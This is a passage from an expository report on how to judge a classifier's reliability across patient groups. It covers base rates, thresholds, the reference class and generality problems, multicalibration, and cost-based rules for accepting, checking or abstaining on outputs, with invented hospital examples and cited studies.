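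| False alarms and true negatives | 95 and 1,805 | 60 and 1,140 |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 89.0% |
| PPV | 45.7% | 91.4% |
| NPV | 98.9% | 87.7% |

The classifier detects the disease equally well in both strata. Its accuracy is lower in the second, but its flags there are twice as likely to be correct, so a user who distrusted every output from that stratum would be doubting the more reliable flags.

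F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, also changes with the base rate. It is 58% in the first stratum and 85% in the second. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox includes a rescaled version of precision called precision gain, which equals 1 − (1 − specificity) / sensitivity and is 0.94 in both strata.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the sample size. Even if a classifier is right exactly 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, a band of ten cases will show an average gap of about 11 points by chance. With 1,000 cases, the average gap is about 1 point. A small stratum will therefore look worse calibrated than a large one unless the evaluator uses a measure that corrects for sample size.

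Sutariya and Petersen used their toolbox on a classifier that detects cancer in photographs of skin. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, but it mostly followed each group's base rate. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, did not differ significantly.

The number of possible answers can also distort a comparison. *InformedXRD* (Friedman, Baggett and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that identify a crystal's symmetry from the pattern it makes when it scatters X-rays. The paper divided 473 patterns by how well a standard method could explain them. The 172 patterns in the "recoverable" stratum belonged to 37 symmetry classes, while the 74 in the "catastrophic" stratum, where the standard method failed, belonged to only 13. Always naming a stratum's most common class would make the worst data look easiest, scoring 28.4% on the catastrophic patterns and 12.2% on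 the recoverable ones.

The main program did the opposite, scoring 11.1% on the recoverable patterns (19 of 172) and 6.8% on the catastrophic ones (5 of 74). Both scores are below what the simple rule would get. When Friedman and colleagues reweighted both strata to the same mix of classes, the scores became 13.2% and 10.8%, which removed about 45% of the gap. However, the 95% interval for the original gap runs from about 3 points in favor of the catastrophic patterns to 12 points in favor of the recoverable ones, so the difference may not be real.

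### One threshold on similar curves

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups because of the threshold. If a classifier gives every patient in one group a score 0.1 higher than it gives similar patients in another, AUROC is the same in both groups. But if both groups have the same threshold, the group with higher scores will have higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

Sutariya and Petersen found this pattern in a chest X-ray classifier with a label for "No finding". For this label, specificity is the share of abnormal images that the classifier does not call normal, so lower specificity means that it calls more patients with disease healthy. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had reported in 2021, but AUROC did not. The classifier's curves of sensitivity against false alarms were similar for Black and white patients,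 but the single threshold fell at different points on them.

The AUROC comparison was not very precise because the test set had at most 35 "No finding" images from each racial group. An AUROC of about 0.8 for one group is therefore uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way. A larger test by Bissoto and colleagues gives better evidence of the same pattern. Their classifier found 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients. It wrongly flagged 11% of the other images of Black patients and 6% of the other images of white patients. AUROC was 0.86 in the 1,164 images of Black patients and 0.85 in the 12,635 images of white patients.

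Comparing the groups' ROC curves helps in choosing a remedy. If the curves are similar, separate thresholds can bring the error rates closer together without retraining. If one curve is lower, thresholds alone can equalise the error rates only by giving the better group worse results than it could have had. In the German clinic, AUROC in dense breasts was 0.99, so almost every cancer scored higher than almost every cancer-free breast. A higher threshold for dense breasts would have removed most of the 26 false alarms while still catching all six cancers, though six are too few to set a threshold for future patients. Roy and colleagues found that separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs on synthetic patients, while recalibrating each group's scores narrowed it in only 19.

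### Gaps that an optimal model would also show

Some gaps in accuracy between groups would remain even with the best possible model, one that always gives the true probability of disease given everything in the image. For example, half of the patients in one group might have a 10% risk and half a 90% risk, while in another group half have a 40% risk and half a 60% risk. The base rate is 50% in both groups, but with a threshold of 50% the model is right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Only more information about the patients in the second group, such as the result of another test, could improve the model's accuracy for them.

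In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out what results an optimal model should show under different assumptions about how groups differ.

| Type of difference | What differs between groups | What to expect from an optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | Good calibration in every group, and equal performance for people with the same inputs |
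| Label shift | The base rate, while the condition looks the same | Equal sensitivity and specificity, if the model isn't told the group |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with a given input | Gaps that remain after matching inputs or base rates |
| Presentation shift | How the condition looks, while the base rate is the same | Gaps that remain after matching inputs or base rates |

The example with base rates of 5% and 40% is a label shift. A flagged person has a 46% chance of disease in the first stratum and a 91% chance in the second, so no single probability can be right for both. Mammograms with biopsy clips are closer to a presentation shift, because the base rate was about the same with and without clips but the images looked different. For all of these differences except covariate shift, giving the model each person's group should improve its predictions.

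To find out which explanation fits, Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation. The evaluator chooses a property that might explain the gap and reweights the whole test population so that this property is as common as in the group of interest. If the weighted performance matches the group's actual performance, the property explains the gap.

In the invented chest-image example, accuracy is 93.7% overall and 76.0% on the portable machine, where more patients are ill. To test whether the base rate explains the difference, the evaluator gives each diseased image a weight of 200 / 650 and each healthy one a weight of 800 / 9,350, so that 20% of the weighted total is diseased, as on the portable machine. Accuracy with these weights is 0.2 × 80.8% + 0.8 × 94.6% = 91.9%, so the base rate accounts for about 2 points of the 18-point difference. The other 16 must come from the images or from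 the kind of patient. The evaluator could next reweight by severity of illness, if someone has recorded it.

Pfohl and colleagues also tried this on Californian census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, differences in recorded characteristics such as age, education and occupation explained much of the gap in performance between groups. They explained less of the gap when a model predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

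Even when a property such as age explains a gap between groups, the gap may be avoidable. Suppose a classifier reads images of older patients poorly because it was trained on few of them, and one group is older than another. Reweighting by age would explain the whole gap, but better training might remove it. Pfohl and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a badly fitted model from a real difference in difficulty. A more direct check would be to compare the model with one trained on more data from older patients.

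Weighting also fails if the way people entered the test set distorts the comparison. In one of their simulations, sick people had a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and 25% in the other, while healthy people had an 80% chance in both. A true base rate of 20% in both groups would then appear to be 13.5% in the first and 7.2% in the second. A model trained on these data would underestimate risk in both groups, and more severely in the second. The model would appear well calibrated on a test set collected the same way, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

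The evaluator needs to know why cases are missing. Ngo and colleagues excluded 1,517 of the 2,118 women they considered because those women had no tissue result or follow-up imaging. If women with dense breasts and suspicious-looking images were especially likely to return for follow-up, the 37% false-alarm rate measured in dense breasts would be higher than the rate among all the clinic's patients with dense breasts.

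## Choosing which past cases apply to a new one

Suppose the invented hospital's classifier flags an image from the portable machine, and a doctor wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. In testing, the classifier was right on 93.7% of all images, 76.0% of portable images, 51.1% of flags and 42.9% of flags on portable images. All four figures are accurate, and the new image belongs to all four groups. It also belongs to groups whose rate nobody has worked out, such as images taken at night.

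### The reference class problem

A reference class is a set of past cases whose success rate someone applies to a new case. Every case belongs to many such sets with different rates, and the data alone don't show which one to use. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach later named.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use a well-known example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. The crowd included ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. These percentages alone are not enough to work out whether Alfred paid, but in this case the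 full counts are. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so Alfred, the only person in both groups, must have been one of them.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) explains why this often fails to pick out one class. Men who weigh over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men in general, but neither contains the other. The narrowest class of all contains only the person in question.

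An American court faced this difficulty when sentencing Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which relied on a class containing only Shonubi. That judgment was overturned because the law required "specific evidence" of the amount. A later estimate used the amounts found on 117 Nigerian smugglers at the same airport between his first and last trips. The analysts could also have chosen all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and each choice would have given a different total.

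### The generality problem

The same difficulty arises in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman, Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process in her eyes and brain happened only once, so only a type of process it belongs to can have a success rate. It belongs to many types, including vision, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid object (the window). These types differ greatly in reliability, so we can't use reliabilism to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until we specify which type matters.

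Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of choosing a type case by case, it must classify beliefs as justified or unjustified in a way we would accept on reflection, and it must describe processes without already assuming which beliefs are justified. They argue that no existing proposal meets all three.

A doctor who believes a classifier's flag faces the same choice of which past cases count. She is relying on a computer, on this classifier, on its flags, and on its flags for portable images, and each description covers a different set of cases. She has to choose among them to determine the probability that the flag is right, which is the reference class problem, and whether she is justified in believing it, which is the generality problem.

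### Reliability over nearby cases

A recent proposal deals with people who accept an AI system's answer without being able to check it. For example, someone who cannot see a photograph might read on a screen that it contains a dog. The developer's tests found over 90% of the system's answers correct, but those tests covered a tiny part of its possible inputs. Most possible grids of pixels are meaningless static, which a typical classifier will still label as some object. It can also mislabel realistic pictures. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues reported that an image classifier recognised vehicles in their usual positions but got 97% of their possible poses wrong, such as when it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough.

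The argument's two premises are that almost every AI system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs, and that people can still form justified beliefs from these systems when they use them on suitable inputs. A reliabilist who accepts both premises has to measure reliability over a limited range of cases, an approach this report calls the local account.

Defining the process more narrowly, for instance as believing the system's answers about ordinary photographs, does not avoid this conclusion. The user reads the answer and believes it whatever the photograph shows, so nothing in the user's thinking separates one process from the other. Counting only the inputs that people typically meet would exclude overturned buses and static, but on the local account this fails too, because typical inputs can themselves include some kinds on which the system is much less reliable than on others.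 The face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* were given ordinary faces, and were far more accurate on some groups than on others.

On the local account, the relevant past cases are those with a similar answer and, among these, those whose input resembles the new one. A classifier may recognise hammers well and printers badly, so its record on printers is little evidence of whether an answer of "hammer" is right. The relevant cases also include those where the classifier should have answered "hammer" but didn't. The argument is that a classifier that misses most hammers isn't good at detecting them, even if it is usually right when it reports one.

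Counting both kinds of case gives

local reliability = true positives / (true positives + false alarms + missed cases)

For the invented classifier on portable images, this formula gives 120 / (120 + 160 + 80), or 33.3%, compared with a PPV of 42.9%. The doctor who has received a flag should use the 42.9%, because a flagged image cannot be a missed case, so missed cases don't affect the chance that her flag is right. A classifier that found half of all hammers and never raised a false alarm would score only 50% by this formula, although all its "hammer" answers would be correct. Missed cases are a good reason to doubt the classifier's ability to find hammers and its answer when it reports none.

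The local account also requires that the reliability not be accidental. David Henderson and Terence Horgan imagine a region full of fake barns where, by chance, every yellow building is a real barn and no other building is. The first barn Fortuna saw was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is always right in this region, but only by luck. On this view, an AI system differs from Fortuna because its developers trained it on cases like those where it succeeds.

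However, reliability that results from training can still be a matter of luck. Training also explains why the older pneumothorax network did well on patients with chest drains, yet that success had little to do with how a collapsed lung looks. The local account does not include an explanation of what makes reliability non-accidental, and until someone supplies one, a hospital cannot use this requirement to decide whether to trust such a network.

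### Splitting too far and not splitting at all

In 2004 James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for choosing the type of process. It starts from processes that solve the same problem by the same method, then splits them by any property that changes the probability of a true belief, until no further split makes a difference. The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the case and needs no more splitting. For example, vision is more reliable in good light and at short distances, so the rule splits it by lighting and distance, but not by the day of the week, which has no effect.

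Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, show that this rule either gives no definite answer or assigns every correct output to a perfectly reliable process and every wrong one to a perfectly unreliable process. The invented classifier raised 1,027 flags, of which 525 were right. Being right is itself a property that changes the probability of being right, so the rule splits the flags into 525 right ones and 502 wrong ones. These classes have success rates of 100% and 0%, so no further split can make a difference, and any broader class would mix right and wrong flags. The doctor learns nothing from this, because she doesn't know which class her flag is in.

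In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa accepts that the objection defeats Beebe's version and adds that the rule can also pick out types with a single member. He proposes a revised statistical rule. Dutant and Olsson consider several repairs, including a restriction to natural kinds, and find serious problems with each.

The practical danger remains even if correctness is banned as a property. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether the patient is over 70 or the image was taken at night, create 1,024 combinations. The 1,027 flags would average about one per combination, and a combination with a single flag has a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A hospital that kept splitting its records would therefore end up close to Beebe's two classes.

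In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons goes to the other extreme. He classifies a process by the steps a person's mind follows and by psychological variables that affect those steps, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina. He does not count the process's tendency to succeed on a subject among these variables. Suppose someone multiplies numbers by adding them. Among positive whole numbers, this works only for 2 × 2, and Lyons points out that the person isn't justified in believing even that answer. He likewise concludes that a birdwatcher who uses one method for every bird is equally justified in all her identifications, even if, unknown to her, she does better on some species than on others.

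The multiplication example shows that a success rate must not come from a class chosen for its successes. The local account avoids this by requiring a range of reasonable size, chosen without regard to the results. For example, if the range contains all products of two whole numbers from 1 to 3, adding the numbers instead gives the right answer in one case out of nine.

Lyons's verdict on the birdwatcher is less useful to someone relying on a classifier. In the invented example with three labels, answers given with about 90% confidence were right 96% of the time for "ship" and 69% for "cat". A user who accepts both without further thought follows the same mental steps each time, so Lyons would count the two beliefs as equally justified. Anyone deciding whether to act on "cat" should still use the 69%, though Lyons's verdict may be a fair assessment of how the user thinks. Lyons himself separates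 the question of which process someone used from that of which surroundings to judge it in, and addresses only the first.

### Who decides what is similar

The local account needs a measure of similarity. One candidate adds up the differences between two cases, after dividing each by the typical spread of that property:

distance = Σ |difference in property k| / typical spread of property k

Dividing each difference by the property's typical spread stops properties with large numbers, such as income, from dominating the distance. Suppose the typical spread is 10 years for age and 8 kilograms for weight, and a new patient is 70 years old and weighs 80 kilograms. A past patient who is 60 and weighs the same is at a distance of 1, and one who is 70 and weighs 64 kilograms is at a distance of 2.

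By this measure the 60-year-old is the better comparison. But the formula includes only the properties someone has listed. If the type of machine isn't listed, a portable image and a fixed-machine image of similar patients will count as near neighbours, although the invented classifier is much more likely to miss disease on the portable one. Listing every pixel wouldn't help, because a slight shift in an X-ray changes thousands of pixels without making the image harder to read. Choosing the properties and their weights amounts to choosing the reference class, and the formula makes that choice explicit without justifying it.

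Whether a belief counts as justified also depends on the width of the range. Henderson and Horgan's other character, Athena, has long experience of real barns and then enters the region of fakes. On the local account, her beliefs about barns there are justified if the region is small compared with the range of similar cases, and unjustified if it fills that range. The range must be neither too small nor too large, and can include only plausible changes to the input (a face with a different nose, but not one with a third eye), but the account gives no rule for finding the boundary.

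Buchholz describes Edward Cheng's proposal to use data to choose the class of past cases, by comparing statistical models whose variables are the properties that define the class. A standard score, the Akaike information criterion, improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra variable, so a property is included only if it improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Buchholz objects that this fails when many properties matter and there are few cases, because a model that uses all the properties will fit accidents of the sample and a simpler model will leave out some that matter.

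Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can avoid this trade-off in some settings, because they can use very many features and still predict new cases well. Roth and Tolbert disagree because equally accurate networks often give the same person different predictions, which suggests to them that each network in effect uses its own reference classes. Good average accuracy on new cases doesn't show which of those predictions is right for that person.

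### One score, several groups

Writers on fairness often ask that a risk score be calibrated within groups, so that, for example, among people with a score of 8, 80% of the women and 80% of the men turn out to have the predicted outcome. They commonly say that the score then means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that it doesn't, because everybody belongs to many groups.

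Her example has eight groups of equal size, one for each combination of two races, two ages and two sexes. Everyone in it has a score of 8. Emily is a white woman aged 20.

| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| White 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together, but not by sex. Calibration gives no reason to group Emily by race rather than sex, so knowing that the score is calibrated by race does not justify concluding that she has an 80% chance of the outcome. Hu adds that anyone who already knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate, and would not need the assurance that calibration by race is supposed to give.

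She also points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because one can always group together the people an imperfect predictor got wrong. Like Beebe's class of wrong answers, that group is useless in practice, because nobody can tell in advance who is in it. Emily's case is harder to dismiss, because whoever reads her score could easily know her sex, race and age. Further facts about Emily could change even the 70%, which seems the natural figure to prefer because it comes from the narrowest group in the table.

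### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot settle the probability for one person, but argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. They rely on multicalibration, a method that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group S in the collection,

|average prediction in S − share of S with the outcome| ≤ ε

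where ε is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap. They may also depend on the predictions themselves, as in "women whom the model gives a 20% risk", so the definition can include ordinary calibration within groups.

To build such a model, a developer starts with any set of predictions and checks each group. If the average prediction for a group is off by more than ε, the developer corrects that group's predictions and checks all the groups again. The simplest correction adds the same amount to every prediction in the group. In an invented example, separate from the chest-image one, a hospital predicts how likely each of 1,000 patients is to return within 12 weeks. It wants its average prediction to be within 2 percentage points of the actual return rate, both for patients who live alone and for patients over 75. It starts by predicting 10% for everybody.

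| Invented patients | Number | Share who return | Start | After correcting "lives alone" | After correcting "over 75" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 and living alone | 200 | 30% | 10% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Living alone, 75 or younger | 200 | 20% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Over 75, living with others | 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| All others | 400 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Of the 400 patients who live alone, 25% return, so the first correction adds 15 points to their predictions. Of the 400 who are over 75, 20% return, but their predictions now average 17.5%, so the next correction adds 2.5 points. This raises the average prediction for patients who live alone to 26.25%. The loop then stops because that average is within 2 points of 25%.

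The loop always stops, because each correction makes the model more accurate. If a group makes up a share μ of the population and its average prediction is off by Δ, the correction lowers the average squared error by μ × Δ². In the example, the first correction lowers it by 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009, from 0.138 to 0.129. Squared error cannot go below zero, so the number of corrections larger than the tolerance is limited.

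A developer who corrected "over 75" first would need four corrections and end with predictions of 27.5%, 22.5%, 15% and 10% for the four rows. Both models are within the tolerance for both groups, but their predictions differ by 2.5 percentage points for 400 of the 1,000 patients. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale. They resolve it by splitting the patients whose predictions differ into two new groups, those for whom the first model predicts the higher risk and those for whom it predicts the lower.

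In the example, the first model predicts a 25% risk for younger patients who live alone, and the second predicts 22.5%. Only 20% of these patients return, so both predictions are too high by more than 2 points. Both models also predict too high a risk for patients over 75 who live with others. After the developers correct both models for these two groups, the models give identical predictions of 27.5%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

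The same reasoning works for any two models. If they differ by more than ε on a large enough share of people, at least one must be wrong by more than ε/2 on a group that anyone can identify from the predictions. Correcting the error on that group improves the model. Repeating this leaves two models that differ by more than ε on at most a share ε of people.

The two models can agree and still be wrong. Both still predict 27.5% for patients who are over 75 and live alone, although 30% of them return. The error remains because nobody had put that combination in the collection and the models never disagreed about it. Hu similarly argues that multicalibration in general may make individual predictions more accurate but doesn't establish which group determines what one person's score means. Her objection is compatible with Roth and Tolbert's reply. A hospital sending nurses to the patients at highest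 risk benefits from a procedure that removes most of the disagreement between its models, but a patient who wants to know her own risk still has no single correct figure.

Roth and Tolbert estimate how much data it takes to reconcile two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1. Bringing them within 5 points of each other for 95% of people, with 95% confidence, takes on the order of 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases with known outcomes. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. By the same formula, bringing the models within 2 points for 98% of people would take about 840,000 cases. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many facts the hospital records about each patient. For multicalibration itself, the amount of data needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of groups, but much faster as the rarest group becomes rarer or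 the tolerance tighter.

The method also applies to a classifier's reliability if the predicted outcome is "this answer is correct". The groups could then be combinations of answer, machine and patient, and the method would estimate the chance that each new answer is correct. The 34,000 cases would far outnumber those in most of the medical studies described so far.

### Four tests for a reference class

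None of these proposals picks out one correct class for every case, but their failures suggest four tests that a usable class should pass.

- Its definition must not depend on whether the output was right. Beebe's rule fails this test, as does any group that someone assembled by collecting errors.
- The user must be able to tell that the new case belongs to it when the output arrives, which rules out classes defined by tumour size.
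- It must contain enough past cases to give a useful estimate. Shonubi's class of one fails.
- No known cause of error, such as the machine, should vary within it.

For the flagged portable image in the chest-image example, the tests give a clear result.

| Possible class | Share correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 93.7% | Mixes two machines and two answers |
| All portable images | 76.0% | Mixes flags and clearances |
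| All flags | 51.1% | Mixes two machines |
| Flags on portable images | 42.9% | Passes, with 280 past cases |
| Correct flags on portable images | 100% | Depends on the flag being right |

The 95% interval for the 42.9% is 37% to 49%, so the doctor can say that the flag is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right. This choice of past cases holds only until someone finds another cause of error. If the classifier turned out to do worse on portable images of patients lying flat, for example, the group of cases would have to be split again.

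The last two tests can conflict. Suppose only 14 of the 280 flagged patients were lying flat, and six of those flags were right. The rate is again 42.9%, but the interval now runs from 21% to 67%. The hospital can collect more cases or use partial pooling. If it does neither, it should give the doctor the wider interval, since the narrower one comes mostly from patients who were not lying flat.

Two overlapping classes may also pass all four tests and give different figures, as with Alfred the scout and Alfred the Canadian. If enough cases belong to both classes, those cases are the natural choice. If there are too few, the hospital can check whether the two figures would lead to the same decision, in which case it doesn't need to choose between them. Otherwise, the past cases don't settle what to do, and the doctor needs more information about the patient.

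## Setting rules for accepting, checking or refusing outputs

In the invented hospital, a flag on a portable image is right 42.9% of the time. To decide whether to treat the patient, check the image or ignore the flag, staff also need to know how harmful each mistake would be and how much a check costs. With rough estimates of both, the hospital can work out the best action for each combination of machine and answer.

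### Costs and thresholds

Let a be the cost of a false alarm, which leads to treating a healthy patient, and b the cost of a missed case, which leaves a sick patient untreated. Treating everyone with a flag costs an average of (1 − PPV) × a per patient, while treating none of them costs PPV × b. Treatment is therefore cheaper when

PPV > a / (a + b)

The 10% threshold for ovarian tumours corresponds to b = 9a, where a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, since 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. At that ratio, the invented hospital should act on flags from both machines. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the hospital should act only on flags from the fixed machine, which has a PPV of 54.2%, compared with 42.9% for the portable one. If it used the overall PPV of 51.1% instead, it would also act on the 280 portable flags, causing 160 false alarms to avoid 120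 missed cases.

For clearances, let k be the cost of a check, such as a radiologist's time, and assume for now that a check finds every missed case. An unchecked clearance costs an average of (1 − NPV) × b, so it is cheaper to leave it unchecked when

1 − NPV < k / b

Suppose a hospital is willing to do up to 50 checks to find one missed case, so it checks any group of clearances in which more than 2% are wrong. The classifier missed disease in 125 of its 8,973 clearances, or 1.4%, so a hospital using the overall figure would check none of them. But the rate was 0.5% on the fixed machine (45 of 8,253) and 11.1% on the portable one (80 of 720). The hospital should therefore check the 720 portable clearances, which contain 80 of the 125 missed cases.

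If each check counts as a loss of 1 and each missed case as a loss of 50, leaving every clearance unchecked gives a loss of 125 × 50 = 6,250, and checking them all gives a loss of 8,973. Checking only the portable ones takes 720 checks and still misses 45 cases, for a total loss of 720 + (45 × 50) = 2,970.

Staff can check flags too. If p is the chance of disease for a given machine and answer, treating costs (1 − p) × a, checking costs k and doing nothing costs p × b. Checking is cheapest when

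k / b < p < 1 − k / a

If a false alarm is as bad as 10 checks, that range is 2% to 90%. The table gives the average loss per image, measured in checks.

| Machine and answer (invented) | Chance of disease | Treat | Check | Do nothing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, flagged | 54.2% | 4.6 | 1 | 27.1 | Check |
| Portable, flagged | 42.9% | 5.7 | 1 | 21.4 | Check |
| Portable, cleared | 11.1% | 8.9 | 1 | 5.6 | Check |
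| Fixed, cleared | 0.5% | 9.9 | 1 | 0.3 | Do nothing |

Under these costs, staff would check 1,747 of the 10,000 images. If a check cost more than ab / (a + b), which is 8.3 in these units, it would never be the cheapest action, and staff would choose only between treating and doing nothing. The idea of a third option besides yes and no is old in pattern recognition. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites C. K. Chow's 1970 work on what he called the reject option.

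The 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.4% to 0.7% for fixed clearances and 9% to 14% for portable ones. Neither includes 2%, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision here. The consequences of each choice are harder to estimate and may differ between machines. Patients too ill to leave their beds might suffer more from a missed case, which would be a further reason to check their images.

Checks can also miss cases. If a check finds only a share s of the cases the classifier missed, the threshold rises from k / b to k / (s × b). At s = 50%, the threshold would be 4%, and checking the portable clearances would still be worthwhile if checks found more than 18% of the misses. A hospital should measure s with the classifier in use, because seeing or expecting its answers may change how well people read an image. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*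 (2025) reports an experiment in which a system withheld its inaccurate predictions from clinicians. Their false alarms returned to the level seen without the system, but they still missed significantly more cases than clinicians working without it.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

Many systems use the classifier's own confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person or another test. The classifier answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers, and usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers.

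The invented classifier with three labels gave every answer with about 70% or 90% confidence, and was overconfident about cats.

| Rule (invented three-label classifier) | Coverage | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,400 of 1,400 (100%) | 1,180 (84.3%) |
| Answer only at about 90% confidence | 1,000 of 1,400 (71.4%) | 900 (90.0%) |
| Answer "ship" or "dog" at either confidence, never "cat" | 1,050 of 1,400 (75.0%) | 956 (91.0%) |

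The last rule covers more cases than the single threshold, and a larger share of its accepted answers are right. However, "dog" at 70% confidence is right only 76% of the time, which the rule's average accuracy doesn't show. Someone who needs every accepted kind of answer to be at least 90% reliable should accept only "ship" and "dog" at 90% confidence, which gives 57% coverage and 95% accuracy.

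Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, estimated the gain from setting a separate confidence threshold for each class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To score an image, they make small changes to it until the classifier is almost certain of its original answer. The more the classifier's internal features have to change, the lower the score. Cats, dogs and birds were the hard classes. For each of the other seven, the classifier was almost always right on the 60% of images with the highest scores. Harikumar and Rana calculate that separate thresholds would cover about 52% of the images at nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for a single threshold.

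The size of that gain depends on what accuracy counts as "nearly 100%". In their results, a single threshold reaches 99.98% accuracy at 40% coverage and 99.65% at 60%. If 99.65% is good enough, one threshold already covers more than 52%. They say a developer could set the class thresholds with a representative test set, but they report no trial of fixed thresholds on new images. The score takes several seconds per image to calculate, which rules out uses that need an immediate answer.

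Besides confidence, disagreement between a classifier and its compressed version can help separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones. Developers often compress a classifier by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Kotla and Gomez, 2026) compares the outputs of full and compressed versions of classifiers that judge whether a breast abnormality is malignant. The compressed ResNet-50 was correct on 30.1% of cases where the two versions' outputs differed strongly, and on 70.8% of the others. Accuracy was 30 percentage points lower in the quarter of answers with the most disagreement than in the rest, and 17 points lower in the quarter with the lowest confidence than in the rest.

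The evidence comes from 384 images, each counted three times because Kotla and Gomez trained every classifier three times. A clinic that can run both versions hardly needs the signal, because it could use the answer from the full ResNet-50, which was right about 70% of the time on the images where the two differed strongly. The comparison is more useful to a developer deciding whether a compressed classifier is good enough to send to clinics that can't run anything larger.

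### Abstention and gaps between groups

Letting a classifier abstain often doesn't help the group where it makes the most mistakes, as Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2021. Their Stanford AI Lab article describes tests on five collections of images and text where classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and the clue was a chest drain, as with pneumothorax. Abstention raised average accuracy but made little difference to accuracy for patients who had fluid and no drain. In a test on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.

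Abstaining when confidence is low can reduce a group's accuracy on the remaining inputs, because the classifier makes some mistakes with high confidence. Jones and colleagues analysed the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. For many common distributions of the margin, including the normal distribution, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it was at least 50% before any abstention, and lowers it if it was below 50%.

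A calculation with two invented groups shows how the gap can grow. Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and average 1 in the strong group and −0.25 in the weak one. The classifier is right whenever the margin is positive. With the threshold at 1, it answers only if the margin is above 1 or below −1.

| Invented groups | Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage with threshold | Accuracy with threshold |
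|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Weak group | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the weak group, wrong answers tend to be more confident than right ones, so the threshold removes about 74% of the right answers but only 62% of the wrong ones. The accuracy gap grows from 44 points to 64, and the weak group also gets fewer answers.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped groups at roughly equal rates when the classifier was about equally accurate in all of them before it abstained on any cases. They achieved roughly equal accuracy with a training method that concentrates on the group with the largest error, which requires group labels for every training case. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstention improves every group if the score meets a condition called sufficiency, which means that among cases with the same score, the probability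 that a given answer is true doesn't depend on the group.

Even where accuracy doesn't suffer, abstention can leave some groups with fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that passing uncertain cases to people isn't neutral, because uncertainty is often concentrated in groups that are rare in the training data. The effect depends on which groups are compared. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict students' answers, with thresholds that made the models abstain on about 20% of cases. The abstention rate was 19% to 22% for every gender group, but 15% to 18% in the younger school years and 22% to 29% in the older ones. The paper doesn't treat this as unfair, since no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of predicting its answers would explain, but it notes that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each group.

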